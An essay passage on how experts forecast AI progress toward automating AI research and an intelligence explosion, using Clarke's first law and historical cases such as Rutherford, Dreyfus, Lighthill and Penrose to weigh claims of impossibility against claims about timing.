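Experts who agree on a milestone may also disagree about whether AI has reached it. In the Cybernews poll, 26% of researchers said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, while 35% thought it was between three and 25 years away. Some of that difference must come from what they meant by the term. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates two claims that a single date can fail to distinguish: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks METR's findings strongly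 support the first and moderately support the second.

A more precise milestone would make disagreements easier to settle. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that AI would have to propose a new approach to post-training and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. The student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change the field's direction, but expected AI to find ways to make pretraining significantly more efficient within a year or two.

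## Clarke's first law and predictions about AI

Most forecasts about AI concern when it will be able to do something, but some critics have claimed that machines cannot do it at all. A popular reply is a maxim by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke: "When a distinguished but elderly scientist states that something is possible ..."

Clarke published his first law in "Hazards of Prophecy: The Failure of Imagination", a chapter of his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He called it Clarke's Law, and it became the first law after he added two more, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*.

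Clarke gave a half-joking definition of "elderly". In physics, mathematics and astronautics it meant over thirty, while in other fields "senile decay is sometimes postponed to the forties". He added that scientists over fifty were good for nothing but board meetings. This definition covers nearly every distinguished scientist, which suggests that age wasn't really his point. His serious explanation was that knowing a lot about a subject can make it harder to imagine what might change it.

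### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Clarke divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. One is a failure of nerve, in which someone has all the relevant facts but can't accept what follows from them. One of his examples, in a later edition of *Profiles of the Future*, is A. W. Bickerton, a professor who argued in 1926, 33 years before a Soviet rocket reached the moon, that nobody could shoot a projectile there. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, whereas a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. But the fuel doesn't have to escape, because a rocket can burn it close to the Earth. Bickerton's figures meant only that each gram of payload needed at least ten grams of fuel.

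The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a similar mistake about aeroplanes. He argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, though he allowed that an entirely new discovery might. At about the same time, the Wright brothers were fitting a petrol engine to a pair of wings, which required no such discovery.

A failure of imagination is reasoning correctly from the known facts without allowing for a crucial one that nobody has discovered yet. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Astronomers later worked it out with the spectroscope, which spreads starlight into its colours. Clarke didn't blame Comte for failing to imagine the spectroscope, but took the case as a warning that a breakthrough can make something easy even when every foreseeable method would fail.

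### What Rutherford ruled out

Clarke's other main example of a failure of imagination was Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. According to Clarke, Rutherford often made fun of people who predicted that we would one day harness the energy in matter. Rutherford died in 1937, and physicists started the first nuclear chain reaction five years later.

Rutherford's best-known remark was narrower than this suggests. In September 1933, aged 62, he gave a talk about bombarding atoms with protons from a new particle accelerator. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes the report in The Times. Rutherford said that on average nobody could expect to obtain energy "in this way", and that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". He was right about the method, because an accelerator uses far more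 energy than its few successful collisions release.

Wikiquote's *Ernest Rutherford* has a fuller version from the Calgary Daily Herald, in which Rutherford added that the knowledge might have practical value some day, though there was no sign of it yet. The headline was "Power Flow From Atoms Impossible".

The method that worked used neutrons. Protons have a positive charge, so the nucleus repels them, but neutrons have no charge and can enter it easily. Rutherford's remark bothered the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of a neutron chain reaction later that year.

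The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a way to release atomic energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded a new weapon. That is hard to prove, though Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people might release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. The reasons he gave ruled out only one way of getting atomic power, and he left open the possibility of others, although "moonshine" sounded like a dismissal of atomic power in general.

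### Dreyfus and chess

The best-known claim that AI could never do something is a myth. Newspapers have reported that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said in the 1960s that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traces the story to a passage in which Dreyfus correctly reported that one program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. The story persisted because Dreyfus himself lost to a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1967.

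Dreyfus's actual claims in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) were more careful, but still partly wrong. He classed chess and Go as "uncomputable games", and held that significant progress on such complex problems "must await computers of an entirely different sort". He thought the only existing prototype was the human brain. But he accepted that a digital computer could in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, which includes chess. So he had some justification for saying on television in 1997, the day after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, that he had never denied that computers could in principle play world-champion chess.

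Martin and Williams reconstruct Dreyfus's case as an argument by elimination. A program can't examine every possible game of chess, because there are at least 10^120 of them. Chess also has no shortcut like the one for nim, a matchstick game in which a short calculation gives the winning move. That leaves rules of thumb for picking promising moves, but Dreyfus thought nobody could write down an expert's skill as rules.

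Deep Blue had a resource that Dreyfus hadn't considered, a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had come up before, the program could check which move strong players had chosen and how those games had ended. It could therefore draw on experts' skill without anyone having to explain it. AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, later took this approach much further.

Dreyfus's doubts about hand-written rules were reasonable, and his main mistake was about the hardware. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that some problems might need a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That is a fair description of neural networks, but they are a new kind of program that runs on digital chips.

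Dreyfus's title compared AI researchers with alchemists, who spent centuries failing to see that chemistry can't turn lead into gold. The comparison also works against him, because physicists can now turn one element into another by changing the nucleus. In both alchemy and chess, the goal was possible but the early method was wrong.

### The Lighthill report

James Lighthill, a mathematician at Cambridge, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. His survey, published in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), made British academics and funders lose confidence in the field for almost a decade. He wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach" and that a general-purpose problem-solving program seemed "as remote as ever". By the 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

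But "out of reach" describes the state of a field at one time, and Lighthill put a date on his most important judgement. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate about anything later. He was right about that, since no such system existed by 2000. He was also right to distrust the scientists who had written to him that human-scale AI was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000.

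Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows so fast that even much faster computers barely help. This is a serious obstacle for programs that search blindly, but those that learn which possibilities to ignore, as AlphaGo did, can avoid much of the problem.

### Penrose and the limits of computation

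The physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose fits Clarke's law better. He has a Nobel Prize, he was 93 in early 2025, and his claim isn't tied to a date. He relies on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic fails to prove some true statements about numbers. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their understanding must involve something other than computation.

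Even Penrose told Times Higher Education that a genuinely intelligent device was possible if we learned to harness the right physics, but he said "it certainly is not going to be via computing". He rules out only computing, which is the method every AI company uses.

The weak point in his argument is that mathematicians can see the unprovable statement is true only if they know the rules are consistent. If our own reasoning followed some very complicated set of rules, we might have no way of knowing whether they were consistent. A computer can also guess, make mistakes and correct them, as people do, rather than reason from one perfectly consistent set of rules.

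The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a useful test of how much Gödel's theorem limits AI in practice. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean checks a proof against fundamental logical axioms. A proof that passes therefore doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, but the Riemann proof does show that the theorem leaves AI room to solve very hard problems.

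People still raise the theorem as a possible limit on AI. The Indian Express' *Gödel and the logical limits of AI*, an editorial from autumn 2026, did so while reporting that Claude had deciphered 16 of Gödel's notebooks in a couple of days, after scholars had struggled with them for years. The theorem does limit formal systems, but it applies equally to what people can prove from a fixed set of axioms, so it gives no reason to think that AI research must remain a human job.

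More recently, in 2025, Penrose said that AI devices "will not be" conscious unless they bring new ideas, as quoted in Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"*. He may be right, but a lack of consciousness wouldn't stop AI from doing research.

### What mathematicians say AI lacks

The doubts leading mathematicians expressed in 2026 were mostly about existing systems. Terence Tao warned in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI was much better at sounding right than at being right. That was a good reason to distrust proofs written in ordinary language, but this weakness matters much less when Lean has checked every step.

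Deutschlandfunk's *Peter Scholze will Lösung mathematischer Probleme nicht der KI überlassen* (2026) reports that Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, said in October that AI had answered questions but had not developed a new theory. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience doubts that current AI could by itself have invented compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build a picture from far fewer measurements. Inventing it meant asking the right questions. Both doubts could be out of date in a year, even if they are correct now.

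*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that OpenAI has produced an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but hasn't really solved it, because a solution must include a proof that people can understand and use. Further proofs alone could not overturn this claim. In 1997 the philosopher Daniel Dennett told Dreyfus that it was time for the sceptics "to start moving the goal posts". The same complaint would be only partly fair here, because mathematicians wanted understanding long before AI could prove anything important. But a critic who says that AI's proofs don't give us understanding is no longer claiming that AI can't find proofs.

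### Scientists who call an explosion possible

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto wrote with Chan and colleagues that an intelligence explosion appears possible. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Hinton and Barto are in their late seventies. By the first half of Clarke's law, they are almost certainly right, though they and their co-authors call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

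It is much harder to find a distinguished older scientist who calls an explosion impossible. Penrose comes closest, but he was talking about intelligence and consciousness. François Chollet put "impossibility" in the title of his essay, but he now argues only, like Toby Walsh and David Thorstad, that an explosion is unlikely or that progress will be slower. Clarke's law gives no reason to think they are wrong.

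The support from Hinton and his co-authors is also weaker than the law implies. A claim that something is possible is usually safest when an example already exists. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. The case for one rests on a plausible mechanism and early measurements, which readers can judge without considering the scientists' age or prestige.

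### Why impossibility is hard to prove

Claims that something is impossible deserve more suspicion than claims that it is possible, because they are harder to prove. One working example proves that something can be done, but to prove that it can't, a critic has to exclude every method, including those nobody has invented. Dreyfus found problems with several ways for a computer to play chess, but he missed one that worked.

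A scientist of any age is right to call something impossible if a physical law or a mathematical proof rules out every method of doing it. Conservation of energy rules out future designs for a perpetual-motion machine as well as existing ones, so engineers don't have to inspect each new design. Mathematicians have proved that no method using only a ruler and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts.

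It helps to ask whether a claim of impossibility rests on a principle of this kind or on the failure of the methods people have tried. Critics of an intelligence explosion have no such principle, because only measurement can show whether diminishing returns would stop the explosion.

### The correct verdicts nobody remembers

The main problem with Clarke's law is that people remember scientists' mistaken claims of impossibility far better than their correct ones. Suppose that distinguished scientists call 100 ideas impossible and are right about 90 of them. The other ten ideas succeed, and writers repeat the embarrassing quotations for a century, while hardly anyone remembers the 90 that failed. Someone who knows only the famous cases will conclude that the scientists were always wrong, when they were right 90% of the time. Even if people also remember three of the correct verdicts, the scientists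 will seem to have been wrong in ten cases out of 13, or 77%.

In this example, the scientists' opinion is informative. Suppose they also call another 100 ideas possible, and 80 of those work. Then 90 of the 200 ideas work, or 45%. Learning that the scientists consider an idea impossible should therefore lower our estimate of its chances from 45% to 10%. Someone who trusted Clarke's law would raise the estimate instead. Still, a 10% chance is enough to justify preparing for an idea that would change the world.

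These numbers are invented. Clarke collected striking mistakes and did not count how often scientists had been right. Another of his lists, in *Profiles of the Future*, partly makes up for this by including 16 things that people had imagined long in advance, whether or not anyone had achieved them. Seven clearly exist, including submarines, telephones and spaceships. The rest include immortality, telepathy and communication with the dead. Clarke chose the list to be provocative, so it can't give a real success rate, but it does show that people have long imagined many things that still don't exist.

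People were already arguing this way before Clarke wrote his law. In the 1930s P. E. Cleator, who founded the British Interplanetary Society, reminded readers that flight had once seemed impossible too. The astronomer Richard Woolley replied in a 1936 review that "an analogy such as this may be misleading". His reply was logically sound, even though he was badly wrong about rockets and called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before the first satellite. The aeroplane showed that experts can be mistaken, but showing that they were mistaken about rockets took calculations about fuel.

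### Asimov's corollary and Clarke's cold fusion

Isaac Asimov saw that defenders of any rejected idea could invoke Clarke's law. In February 1977, while writing about the popularity of pseudoscience, he proposed the corollary that when distinguished but elderly scientists denounce an idea and the public supports it "with great fervour and emotion", the scientists are probably right after all. SF Encyclopedia gives the corollary in full.

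The corollary makes sense because an idea can become popular without much evidence if it is comforting or exciting. The corollary doesn't fit the intelligence explosion well, because many of the people who take the idea most seriously are AI researchers. Still, researchers can also become too enthusiastic about an idea.

Clarke himself was open to cold fusion, one of the best-known rejected ideas in modern physics. In 1989 two chemists, one of them the eminent Martin Fleischmann, then in his early sixties, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce the result, and most researchers soon dismissed it. Ten years later Clarke, aged 81, gently scolded a group of Scientific American editors for not taking cold fusion seriously enough, as Collins recalls in *Remembering Sir Arthur C. Clarke, 1917-2008*. He still expected the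 few remaining experimenters to make a revolutionary discovery.

Cold fusion counts against both halves of the law. Fleischmann, a distinguished older scientist, said it was possible, and the many scientists who rejected his claim appear to have been right. Clarke's open-mindedness misled him about cold fusion, but it would have served him well in 1900, when people were dismissing aeroplanes, and the law gives no way to tell the two situations apart.

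### "Never" and "soon"

Clarke did not mean his law to predict dates. "My only concern is with what, not with when," he wrote in the introduction to *Profiles of the Future*, where he treated ten years and ten thousand as equivalent for his purposes. He had tried dates elsewhere, as in a novel he wrote in 1947 that put the moon landing in 1978. Most readers thought that wildly optimistic, but it was nine years too late. He also never imagined that people would reach the moon and then stop going. In 1999 he wrote that the time of their return depended on politics and economics as much as on technology.

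Some people have been right about what was possible in AI but wrong about when. John McCarthy attacked Lighthill's pessimism in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He thought that computers could eventually play master-level chess, and he had bet £250 that a program would beat the chess master David Levy by 1978. Levy beat the best program that year, so McCarthy lost the bet. Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine was also too early.

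Even Clarke sometimes blurred the difference. He called the American neglect of long-range rockets after the war the greatest failure of nerve in history. One of his examples was Vannevar Bush, who had led American scientific research during the war and told senators in 1945 that an accurate intercontinental missile was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957. Bush's advice was bad, but whether his prediction was wrong depends on how accurate the first missiles had to be and whether 12 years counts as "many".

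Clarke's cases are a fair reply to the claim that AI will never do research without people, because they show how often a new method has got round an apparently permanent obstacle. They don't address the claim that AI won't do it within ten years. That claim might also be wrong, but refuting it takes evidence about how fast AI is improving and what it still can't do. If Clarke was right that nobody can anticipate breakthroughs, the lack of a needed breakthrough doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion is far away, but it also gives no reason to expect one soon.
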